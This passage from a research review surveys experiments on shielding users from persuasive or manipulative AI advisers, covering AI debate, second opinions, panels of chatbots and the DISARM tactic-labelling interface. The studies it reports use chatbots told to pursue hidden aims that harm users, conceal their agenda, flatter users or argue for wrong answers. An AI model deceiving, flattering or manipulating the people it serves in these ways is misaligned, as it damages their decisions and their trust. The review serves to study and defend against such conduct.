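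How well an account fit the data affected people's choices less than the theory assumes. On a scale where 1 is the best possible fit, improving one account's fit by 0.1 raised its chance of being chosen by about 3 percentage points. The researchers estimate that even a perfectly fitting account would be chosen over the worst-fitting one possible only about 80% of the time. People evidently choose partly on fit and partly at random, or for reasons the model leaves out.

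Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors from conflicted advisers, with 90 investors in each test. In this part of the study, the advisers knew the true account. Without protection, investors' estimates were off by 15.3 points on average.

| Protection | Change in average error (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Investors learned what their adviser stood to gain | −0.7 | −2.7 to 1.2 |
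| Investors gave their own account of the data first | +0.5 | −1.4 to 2.3 |
| Advisers could not see the company's record | −0.1 | −1.6 to 1.3 |

None of the three had a statistically significant effect, and the intervals (calculated from the published standard errors) rule out large benefits. The second result is discouraging, since one might hope that thinking for themselves first would help people resist persuasion. The third is more surprising, because an adviser who can't see the data can't tailor a story to it. Perhaps these advisers could guess roughly what the data looked like from the true account.

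Disclosure made investors more sceptical of conflicted advisers, but about 30% of those advisers' accounts were true. Compared with investors who had no disclosure, they ended about 1.6 points closer to the truth when the adviser had lied and 2.4 points further from it when the adviser had been honest. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the harm from doubting honest advisers was not significant on its own. This may help explain why disclosure had disappointing results in the fund and book experiments. Distrust should do less harm when the adviser knows no more than the investor, and Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered an experiment that adds disclosure to that setting.

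Other investors saw either the adviser's full explanation or only its claim about the current chance of success. On average, the explanation made no difference to how close investors came to the adviser's claim. The explanations that fit the data worst left investors about 3 points further from the claim than no explanation did, while those that fit best brought them less than 1 point closer. Asking for an explanation therefore exposes advisers whose stories fit the data poorly, but a language model asked to make its story fit the data is unlikely to be one of them.

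### The case for debate

The strongest argument that conflict helps is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this argument in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), where they proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short turns before a human judge, rewarding each for winning. They hoped this would make lying a losing strategy.

An opponent might expose a persuasive argument because a long argument can fail at a single point. Suppose an adviser gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A user who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. An opponent who knows where it is can point to it, so the user has to check only that step. If the adviser defends the step with a further argument, the opponent can attack the weakest part of the defence, and so on until they reach a claim the user can check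 directly.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who checks a single adviser's proof can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose correct answers have proofs short enough to check. With two debaters, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check.

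In the fund example, a debater could challenge the seller's story without offering a better one, by asking who managed the fund in year three. If the annual report names the same manager in every year, the evidence is impossible under the seller's rule, and the rule's fit falls to zero. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, users hear each story once and pick one, and in Barron and Fries's experiment, investors had no way to find out when the chief executive had changed. Neither allows an opponent to expose a lie by pointing to a decisive fact, which is what is supposed to make debate work.

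But many misleading arguments contain no lie. If the manager really did change in year four, the two sides would have to argue about how much the old results matter, and no document could settle that. The user would again have to choose between interpretations, with all the problems described above. Debate should therefore protect people better from invented facts than from slanted interpretations of real ones.

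The outcome also depends on how well the user judges the arguments. A dishonest debater can attack a true step as easily as an honest one can attack a false step, and will pick the step on which the user is easiest to confuse. If users judge such steps correctly only 70% of the time, a debate decided by one of them will give the wrong answer 30% of the time, however good the honest debater is. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell accepted that debate relies on biased human judgement, and that theory can't show whether people judge well enough. They called for experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers have since run experiments with AI debaters too, which the next section covers.

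### When the adviser can predict the second opinion

Many users can already get conflicting advice easily by asking their own chatbot about a bank's or an employer's recommendation. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, point out that the bank can ask the same chatbot first. Their paper presents a mathematical model and has no human participants.

In the model, the user averages the available numbers, weighting each by how much they trust its source. The adviser tries to bring the final decision as close as possible to a target. It knows what number the personal AI will give, but not whether this user will ask the personal AI.

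Suppose a bank wants a customer to pay £600 a month into its savings plan. The customer was thinking of £200, and their personal AI also recommends £200. The customer gives equal weight to their own view and each recommendation they receive. If the customer never consults the AI, the bank should recommend £1,000, since the average of £200 and £1,000 is £600. If the customer always consults it, the bank should recommend £1,400, since the average of £200, £200 and £1,400 is £600.

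| Chance that the customer asks the AI | Bank recommends | Customer pays without asking | Customer pays after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £1,000 | £600 | – |
| 50% | £1,123 | £662 | £508 |
| 100% | £1,400 | – | £600 |

A second opinion that the bank can fully predict is therefore useless to the customer if they always ask for it. The bank does worst when it can't tell whether they will ask, and with these weights its losses peak at 60%. But the bank's loss doesn't mean the customer is protected, because they still pay £508 or £662 instead of something near £200.

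Liu and Sinchaisri's adviser need not be dishonest, since its target could be the right answer. Exaggerating would then correct for a personal AI that is wrong. They also consider an adviser that can't exaggerate, perhaps because of regulation, and instead spends money to become more trusted, for example by getting a certificate. Wider use of personal AI reduces the incentive to spend this money if the AI already brings users close enough to the adviser's target.

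The model's weakest assumption is that customers keep trusting the bank however extreme its advice becomes. Someone who had planned to save £200, and whose own chatbot agreed, would surely be suspicious of a bank that recommended £1,400. A real bank would have to keep its advice believable, which would limit how far it could offset the chatbot's. A chatbot's advice is also harder to predict than in the model when the chatbot remembers its user's circumstances or gives different answers to the same question.

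A real adviser that can predict the personal AI's interpretation could still prepare one that fits the evidence better, as the human advisers did when they saw the computer's account in advance. The personal AI in the model gives a fixed number and never sees the adviser's argument. A user could instead paste the bank's reasoning into a chatbot and ask which claim would be easiest to check. That would use the chatbot more like a debater, and the bank would find it harder to prepare for.

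## Does hearing the opposing case protect people?

In theory, an opponent can show a user the one false step in a persuasive argument, but the user may instead pick whichever story best fits the evidence, even if it is false. In experiments, hearing both sides has protected people when a single adviser was wrong half the time, but it has done little when the adviser was usually right. Seeing several AI opinions side by side has sometimes made people easier to mislead.

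### Debates about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. The researchers chose 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles and that non-experts would find hard to judge, so a mainstream outlook didn't guarantee the right answer.

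Participants gave a first answer and a confidence rating, then went through a debate or a consultancy. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the participant could question either of them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was correct in about half the sessions. This also took three rounds, and the participant could ask questions. Both kinds of adviser had reference sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each type.

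| Participants | Right answers before and after debate | Right answers before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate had a small part of its overall lead over consultancy from the start. Measured from people's first answers, its lead was 8.3 points. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

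Mainstream participants did better after a debate than after a consultancy because they kept more of their right first answers. They went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all debate sessions and 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, which means they abandoned about 13% of their right first answers after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. They corrected their wrong first answers about equally often, 43% of the time after a debate and 42% after a consultancy.

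Sceptics seem to have resisted the consultant's misleading advice better than mainstream participants did. When the consultant argued against a right first answer, sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time, compared with 39.5% for mainstream participants. When it endorsed a wrong first answer, 27.7% of sceptics' final answers were right, compared with 9.3% for mainstream participants. People who doubt official sources may also doubt a chatbot, and so have less need for a second one to argue against it. But the difference in how much debate helped the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

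Debate also left people's confidence closer to the truth. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average of

(confidence − result)²

where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. The average was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Saying "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, so people who had heard one adviser would have done better to claim no knowledge at all.

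Better accuracy explains only part of that gap. If people had always given their actual success rate as their confidence, they would have scored 0.21 after debates and 0.24 after consultancies. The rest comes from how poorly their confidence matched which answers were right. Even after debates, people were overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than 896 sessions might suggest, because they came from 68 people and some of the statistical tests appear to treat the sessions as independent. The reported averages (6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per participant) also imply that only about 51 of the 68 did any debates. The debates and consultancies therefore involved slightly different groups of people, although first answers were about equally good in both.

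### An adviser that is usually right

Most people who ask a chatbot a question get the answer its training favours, rather than a side chosen at random. On many subjects that answer is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this more ordinary case in *Confirmation Bias*.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. All could chat freely with an AI that got 75% of the questions right on its own. People who only chatted got 69% right, significantly less than they would have got by copying the AI. People who first read the AI's arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the AI's own score.

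A longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, adds that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. But reading both gave no significant overall advantage and didn't make people more accurate than the AI.

The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Participants rated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, and rated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI before giving a final rating. They knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

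That is roughly 16 hours of research per person, and it still didn't beat copying GPT-4's answers. The group with the list scored 73%, the group without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," one wrote. Finding no contradiction can reasonably make a user more confident in the AI, even when the AI is wrong. Suppose a user is 75% sure that the AI is right, and that a search would find a contradiction in 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong and in none where it is right. If the search finds nothing, the user's confidence should rise to 81%. This will happen in 70% of the cases where the AI is wrong.

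But confidence should still fall on average across the AI's wrong answers. In the example, it drops to zero in 30% of those cases and rises to 81% in the rest, for an average of 57%. The participants' average confidence rose instead, which suggests that they treated an empty search as much stronger evidence than it was.

GPT-4's list of research questions was also a weak challenge to its own answers. When GPT-4 had given a wrong answer, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. The experiment provides little evidence about debate, because nobody in it argued for the other side, but it does show how poorly people may check an adviser when they have to find the opposing case themselves.

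### How the two results fit together

The biggest difference is how often the single adviser was right. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who heard a consultant argue for the right answer ended up right about 84% of the time, and people who heard one argue for the wrong answer about 37% of the time. These rates make it possible to estimate how people would have done with a better or worse consultant:

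accuracy = 84% × share of right advice + 37% × share of wrong advice

| Adviser is right | User decides after hearing the adviser | User always copies the adviser | User hears a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 49% | 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

On this estimate, debate stops helping once the adviser is right about 70% of the time. With an adviser as good as the one in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, the best policy would have been to copy it, as it was in those experiments. The table assumes that people respond to good and bad advisers in the same way. They would probably learn to follow a very good adviser more, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that they learn this only if someone tells them afterwards which answers were right.

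Debate gives the same result in every row because it hides which answer the AI would have given if simply asked. When the AI is usually right, this removes valuable evidence. When the adviser has a conflict of interest, its choice of answer may reflect only who is paying. Debate therefore lowers accuracy by a few points with a good adviser but raises it by many with a bad one. Users who don't know which kind they have might reasonably accept that.

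The number of turns may matter too. Debate is supposed to make lying difficult because an opponent can follow up on an evasive answer, which isn't possible if each side speaks only once. The COVID-19 participants heard three rounds of argument and could put one debater's point to the other. Recchia and colleagues' participants read one argument for each side, with no rebuttals. No experiment described here varied only the number of turns, so the size of its effect is unknown.

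People's prior knowledge probably matters too. Most people know something about masks and vaccines, but very few can judge a dispute about Lojban grammar. Users who can't follow either argument may judge the debate only by its style.

Recchia and colleagues argue that any protective scheme should have to beat simple deference, where the user copies whatever the AI would answer. They don't know of any public test in which a scheme has done so with human users and a leading model that picked its own side. They also doubt an earlier positive result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot beat both people alone and the chatbot alone. They went through that experiment's transcripts for the factual questions and found that people who ended up right had sent 4.5 messages on average, while those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6.

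The researchers suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the chatbot. This would produce better results than the person or the chatbot alone, even if nobody spotted a bad argument, but the advantage would disappear once the chatbot knew everything the user did. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the message counts don't show that talking longer did any harm.

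Deferring to the adviser is the right benchmark when the adviser is honest, but a strange one when the adviser is a seller's chatbot. In the fund experiment, a customer who deferred to the chatbot would have bought the worse fund whenever the chatbot was instructed to promote it. With a seller's chatbot, the opposing case only needs to lead the customer to a better choice than they would have made after hearing the seller alone.

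If people judge debates no better than an AI does, an AI could judge for them. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o got 69.8% of the claims right after reading debates, almost the same as the human participants. It got 78.5% right when the researchers told it to answer as a person with a particular participant's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew that background. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 was no more accurate after debates than after consultancies. An AI judge can evidently become entrenched too, since debate made the model 2 to 8 points more accurate when the researchers had given it a correct belief to start with and 5 to 9 points less accurate when they had given it a wrong one.

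### Arguing back only when trust is high

The COVID-19 debate sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, and few people would sit through a full debate for every question. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried a quicker approach in which the AI raised objections to its own advice only when the user seemed too trusting.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. Graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. They answered each problem before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

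In one condition, whenever trust was above 8, the next recommendation came with a "counter-explanation", one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Among the high-trust cases where the user and the AI had initially disagreed, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23% and accuracy rose by 8 to 20%, depending on the task and on how well calibrated the AI was. The combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by 19 to 36%, so the added caution apparently did not lead people to reject more good advice.

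Showing objections every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw objections did worse when their trust was high than people who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read objections less closely when they always appear. If so, any permanent box of opposing arguments under a chatbot's replies would have this problem.

Some of the benefit of hearing objections may have come from having to wait before answering. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced errors, without any new information. When the AI explained its advice, the researchers made people wait 15 seconds before answering so that they would read the explanation, and they probably did the same with the objections.

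Another weakness of the comparison is that trust changed during the session, partly in response to the objections. People who reached high trust while hearing objections may therefore have differed from those who reached it without hearing any. The groups were also small, with 30 graduates or 20 doctors in each.

Outside the laboratory, the AI would have to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of a session, and none reliably identified moments of high trust. A reliable method would also be dangerous, because a seller's chatbot could use it to recommend the seller's worst product when a customer trusted the chatbot most. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using models of user trust to manipulate people, but a company selling something has more reason to use them that way than to supply objections to its own advice.

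### Panels of AI advisers

People can also get a second opinion by asking several chatbots the same question. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. They saw advice, with written reasons, from one, three or five AIs, each right exactly 70% of the time.

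Three AIs were better than one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

Whether the AIs agreed mattered more. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from that of the majority in a panel of three AIs.

| Task | Switched to a right majority (unanimous / 2–1) | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority (unanimous / 2–1) |
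|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much better at resisting a wrong majority, but it also made them ignore a right majority much more often. In the income task, the dissenter led people to reject about as much good advice as bad. In the other two tasks, it led them to reject somewhat more bad advice than good, though those figures are rough because few unanimous panels were wrong.

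Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. When they split 2–1, the majority is only as reliable as a single adviser, at 70%, because two opposing votes cancel out. The same is true of a 3–2 split among five. Yet people switched to a 3–2 majority in only 21% to 30% of disagreements, while people with a single AI switched in 33% to 54%. After a 3–2 split, people were no more accurate than before they saw any advice. Some participants said that disagreement among the AIs confused them.

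The 93% figure assumes that the advisers' errors are unrelated. If the advisers are all copies of one that is right 70% of the time, their majority is also right only 70% of the time. Chatbots trained on much the same text will often make the same mistakes, and a company can run a hundred copies of one model under different names. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that such an "artificial majority" would be far easier to assemble than a crowd of human accomplices.

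### When one AI shows its separate opinions

A single AI can also produce several opinions from different kinds of data. In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. The researchers chose cars for which the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed, so agreement between them did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right.

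| Separate verdicts | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden from the user | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden from the user | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People followed the AI more when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved the same as if they hadn't seen them. Showing the separate verdicts changed how often people followed the AI, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

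This result suggests that visible conflict may not put users on their guard, but the experiment was a harsh test. Disagreement predicts errors in many real systems, but it didn't in this experiment, so participants were right not to treat it as a warning. Nobody told them what disagreement meant or which answers had been right, so they couldn't have learned to use it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would at least remove the false reassurance of seeing them agree.

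The participants would again have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. They were right 61.8% of the time when they saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% when they saw separate verdicts and written explanations, while the AI was right 75% of the time. They overruled the AI in about three out of ten decisions, and the AI was right in two thirds of those.

### Does conflict expose the tactic or only weaken it?

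Hearing the opposing case seems mostly to weaken the adviser's influence rather than help people tell good advice from bad. If it helped people see what was wrong with an argument, they would reject more bad advice and still accept good advice. Instead, when members of a panel disagree, people largely seem to accept less of both. In the used-car study, visible conflict had no effect.

Debate raised people's accuracy from about 63% to 70%. If the two sides had merely cancelled out, people would have kept their first answers, so something in the arguments helped them towards the truth. The objections shown when trust was high also seem to have made people more discerning, although the delay may have contributed.

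Even so, people can reach the right answer without seeing how the other adviser tried to mislead them. Two AI models classified the persuasion methods used in the COVID-19 sessions. According to both, debaters presented conflicting evidence in 67% of cases, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants, but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%. So the debaters mostly supplied facts the other side had left out, and rarely challenged its reasoning. A participant might learn that a claim about masks was false but not how the losing debater had made it sound true, and would then be no better prepared for the next adviser that argued the same way.

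None of these experiments measured whether participants could identify a manipulative tactic, so this is an inference. Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them does change how they see it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who saw this disclosure argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, and the chatbot's effect on them was 6.8 points smaller.

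An opposing adviser is also a persuader. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot that argued against their views less than they trusted the other chatbots, yet it changed their opinions more, so low trust apparently gave them little protection. It therefore matters a great deal who supplies the opposition. A bank that provided both sides of a debate about its funds could give the better fund a weak advocate, leaving customers who bought the worse fund believing they had heard the case against it.

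## Do warnings and labels that name the tactics protect people?

Tactic labels are a more direct protection than an opposing adviser. They are notices in the chat that name the manipulative tactic used in a reply. In a 2026 experiment, users who saw these labels moved much less towards a manipulative chatbot's goal than users who didn't. Plain warnings have also worked in several experiments, though not in all, and they can reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad. The main obstacle for labels is accuracy, because those in the 2026 experiment came from the chatbot's own plans, and software that reads only the text can't yet find the same tactics reliably.

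### Labels that appear during the chat

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM ("Disclosing Incentives and Strategies to Aid Resistance to Manipulation"). They first interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype. The participants noticed short tags under the chatbot's replies but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, which some found overwhelming. The researchers dropped the panel and kept the tags.

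In the final version, the conversation starts normally. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Tags also appear under earlier replies that used a tactic, so users can see that the manipulation began while the chat still felt ordinary.

After a short tutorial, users decide how much more to read. They can click a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (such as flattery or scarcity), how it may work on them and the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label shows the share of replies that used a tactic, the tactics and incentives so far, and what a better assistant would have done. It stays collapsed in a corner, signals when a new manipulative reply arrives, and opens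 fully at the end.

The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a hidden aim that would harm the user. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the aim might be to nudge them towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot chose from the 17 tactics that Shen and colleagues list. Before each reply, it wrote a plan with at most one tactic and one incentive, and DISARM's labels came from this plan. It was also instructed to vary its tactics and back off when users resisted.

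Smith and colleagues analysed data from 488 Americans, of whom 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM. Participants rated their belief in eight statements, and their confidence, from 0 to 100. They then chose a topic on which both ratings were low, sent the chatbot seven to ten messages, and rated the statement again.

| Measure | Ordinary chat | DISARM | Difference (standard deviations) |
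|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Rise in confidence (points out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 | 0.02 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Chatbot seemed ethical (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot seemed capable (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.1 | 0.52 |
| Intention to act on some of the advice (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.52 |

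DISARM reduced the average belief shift from 15.3 points to 3.3, a drop of about 12 points (95% interval 8 to 16), or 78%. The 12-point drop is more reliable than the percentage because people discussed statements they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise the next time anyway. That would inflate both averages but not the difference between them.

DISARM users' confidence in their ratings rose as much as the other users' did, so the labels apparently didn't leave them unsure what to think. Their intention to act on the advice fell, but less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions did. Smith and colleagues conclude that awareness alone is a poor measure of protection, since a user can recognise manipulation and still follow the advice.

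Telling people during the conversation seems to have worked better than telling them more afterwards. When the researchers revealed the hidden aim at the end, the ordinary-chat group's intention to act fell from 4.2 to 3.6. DISARM users' intention was already lower, at 3.2, before this explanation, and fell to 2.8 after it.

All these measures are self-reports, and nobody had money at stake. Participants who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds. This could explain some of the 12-point difference, though it's hard to say how much.

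### How people answered a labelled chatbot

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent into five groups. A few messages belonged to more than one group.

| What the message did | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resistance | 40.5% | +0.28 |
| Disputed the argument | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Tried to redirect the chatbot | 24.0% | −0.13 |
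| Expressed disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% | −0.08 (not significant) |

The 40.5% includes messages sent before the notice, when users had no particular reason to resist, so it isn't the share of warnings that people ignored. Conversations averaged about eight messages, and two or three of those came before the notice. The "without resistance" group also includes curt refusals, such as "just declining". But about half of the messages that "redirected" the chatbot asked it to be more specific, for example by naming particular stocks, and some of these users may have wanted more of the advice. The researchers didn't sort messages from the ordinary chat, so the figures can't show whether the labels made people push back more.

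People who resisted more also moved less towards the chatbot's aim. This doesn't show that resisting protected them, because people who found the advice unconvincing would both argue more and change their minds less.

Few people challenged the chatbot's motives, but this isn't clearly a failure. The chatbot was instructed never to reveal its agenda, so asking about it would mostly have produced another persuasive reply. Leaving the conversation would have been more sensible, but participants had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot" that makes users feel safe enough to keep talking to a system they should abandon. They suggest offering a clear way out, such as a switch to another assistant.

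### Does the label need to name the tactic?

DISARM users saw the notice, tags, explanations, hidden incentive and summary together. No group saw only some of these, so the notice alone may have produced much of the benefit.

Plain warnings have worked quite well in other experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with chatbots that argued against their political views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. In the first of two studies, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

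Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second study, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this didn't significantly reduce its influence further. The percentage is rough. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, which would suggest a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain.

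*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a disclosure of intent that roughly halved the chatbot's effect. The disclosure quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal. It revealed that the chatbot was using facts and evidence to persuade, which few people would call a trick.

Much of the protection therefore seems to come from learning that the chatbot is trying to change your mind. That would also explain how tactic labels can help even though lists of tactics added little to a chatbot's influence in earlier experiments. Users may treat a label such as "flattery" mainly as a sign that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. DISARM's 78% reduction is larger than those from plain warnings, but the chatbots, topics and measures all differed. An experiment that gave some people only the notice and others the notice with labels would show whether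 the labels add anything.

### Warnings about flattery

Warnings have been less successful with a chatbot that agrees with the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people described a real conflict in their lives to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One version of the banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a stronger version added that this had been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing.

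Both banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither had a significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologise or make amends.

This is weaker evidence against the warnings than it first appears. The confidence intervals are consistent with the warnings having reduced people's sense of being in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Every participant was also exposed to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed. Even so, an effect as large as DISARM's 0.5 looks very unlikely.

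One explanation is that the warnings didn't affect how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings may be what makes flattery work. A simpler reason may also be that a political chatbot pushes people towards something they don't yet believe, so a warning gives them a reason to keep their current view, whereas a flattering chatbot tells them they were right all along. To resist flattery, they have to give up a comfortable view of themselves, and a banner saying the chatbot "may" be wrong doesn't offer them another. Labels on individual replies might work better because they are harder to dismiss as applying to other people, but this study didn't test them.

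### When the chatbot is right

Every participant in the DISARM experiment met a manipulative chatbot, so every warning was correct. The experiment therefore can't show how false alarms would affect people's trust in an honest adviser, and false alarms could be common outside the laboratory. Suppose a detector flags 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 50 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative, it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two thirds of its warnings will be false.

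*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives some idea of the downside. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

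Beforehand, one group saw a blank screen, and a second read a general notice that AI systems may have biases despite efforts to correct them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to Donald Trump's inauguration.

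Without a warning, people's agreement with their mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, which added information about Altman, it fell by 0.86 points, so that warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The warning about training data alone cut it by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

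The warnings blocked the correction of beliefs that most economists consider mistaken, though some of these questions are open to dispute and ChatGPT itself decided what the consensus was. The warnings had this effect whether or not the mistaken belief was one that the person's own party tends to hold, so people resisted correction even where the alleged bias was not relevant.

People who read the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more than the control group, even though the chatbot was mostly right. A warning should encourage careful scrutiny, so active resistance is a poor sign that it has worked unless someone also checks whether the advice people resisted was wrong.

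The researchers made the same chatbot look hostile to both parties by choosing different statements for each, all of them true. A company or politician could do the same to an honest adviser that gives unwelcome answers. Warnings are also a form of persuasion, and users need some reason to trust whoever writes them.

The general notice about bias had no detectable effect, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning did. Perhaps this is because their warning described a motive, while the notice described a flaw that developers were trying to fix. People may become warier when they learn that somebody may be using a chatbot to persuade them than when they learn that it makes mistakes.

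Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in generative AI as a whole, with a change of −0.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval from −2.4 to 0.7). This is reassuring, but their chatbots were also trying to persuade, so it is weak evidence of how people would treat the next honest answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a small drop in general trust. In the DISARM experiment, DISARM users' belief that AI assistants have users' best interests at heart fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. It hardly changed in the other group, even though everyone had learned about the manipulation by then.

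### Can software find the tactics by reading the text?

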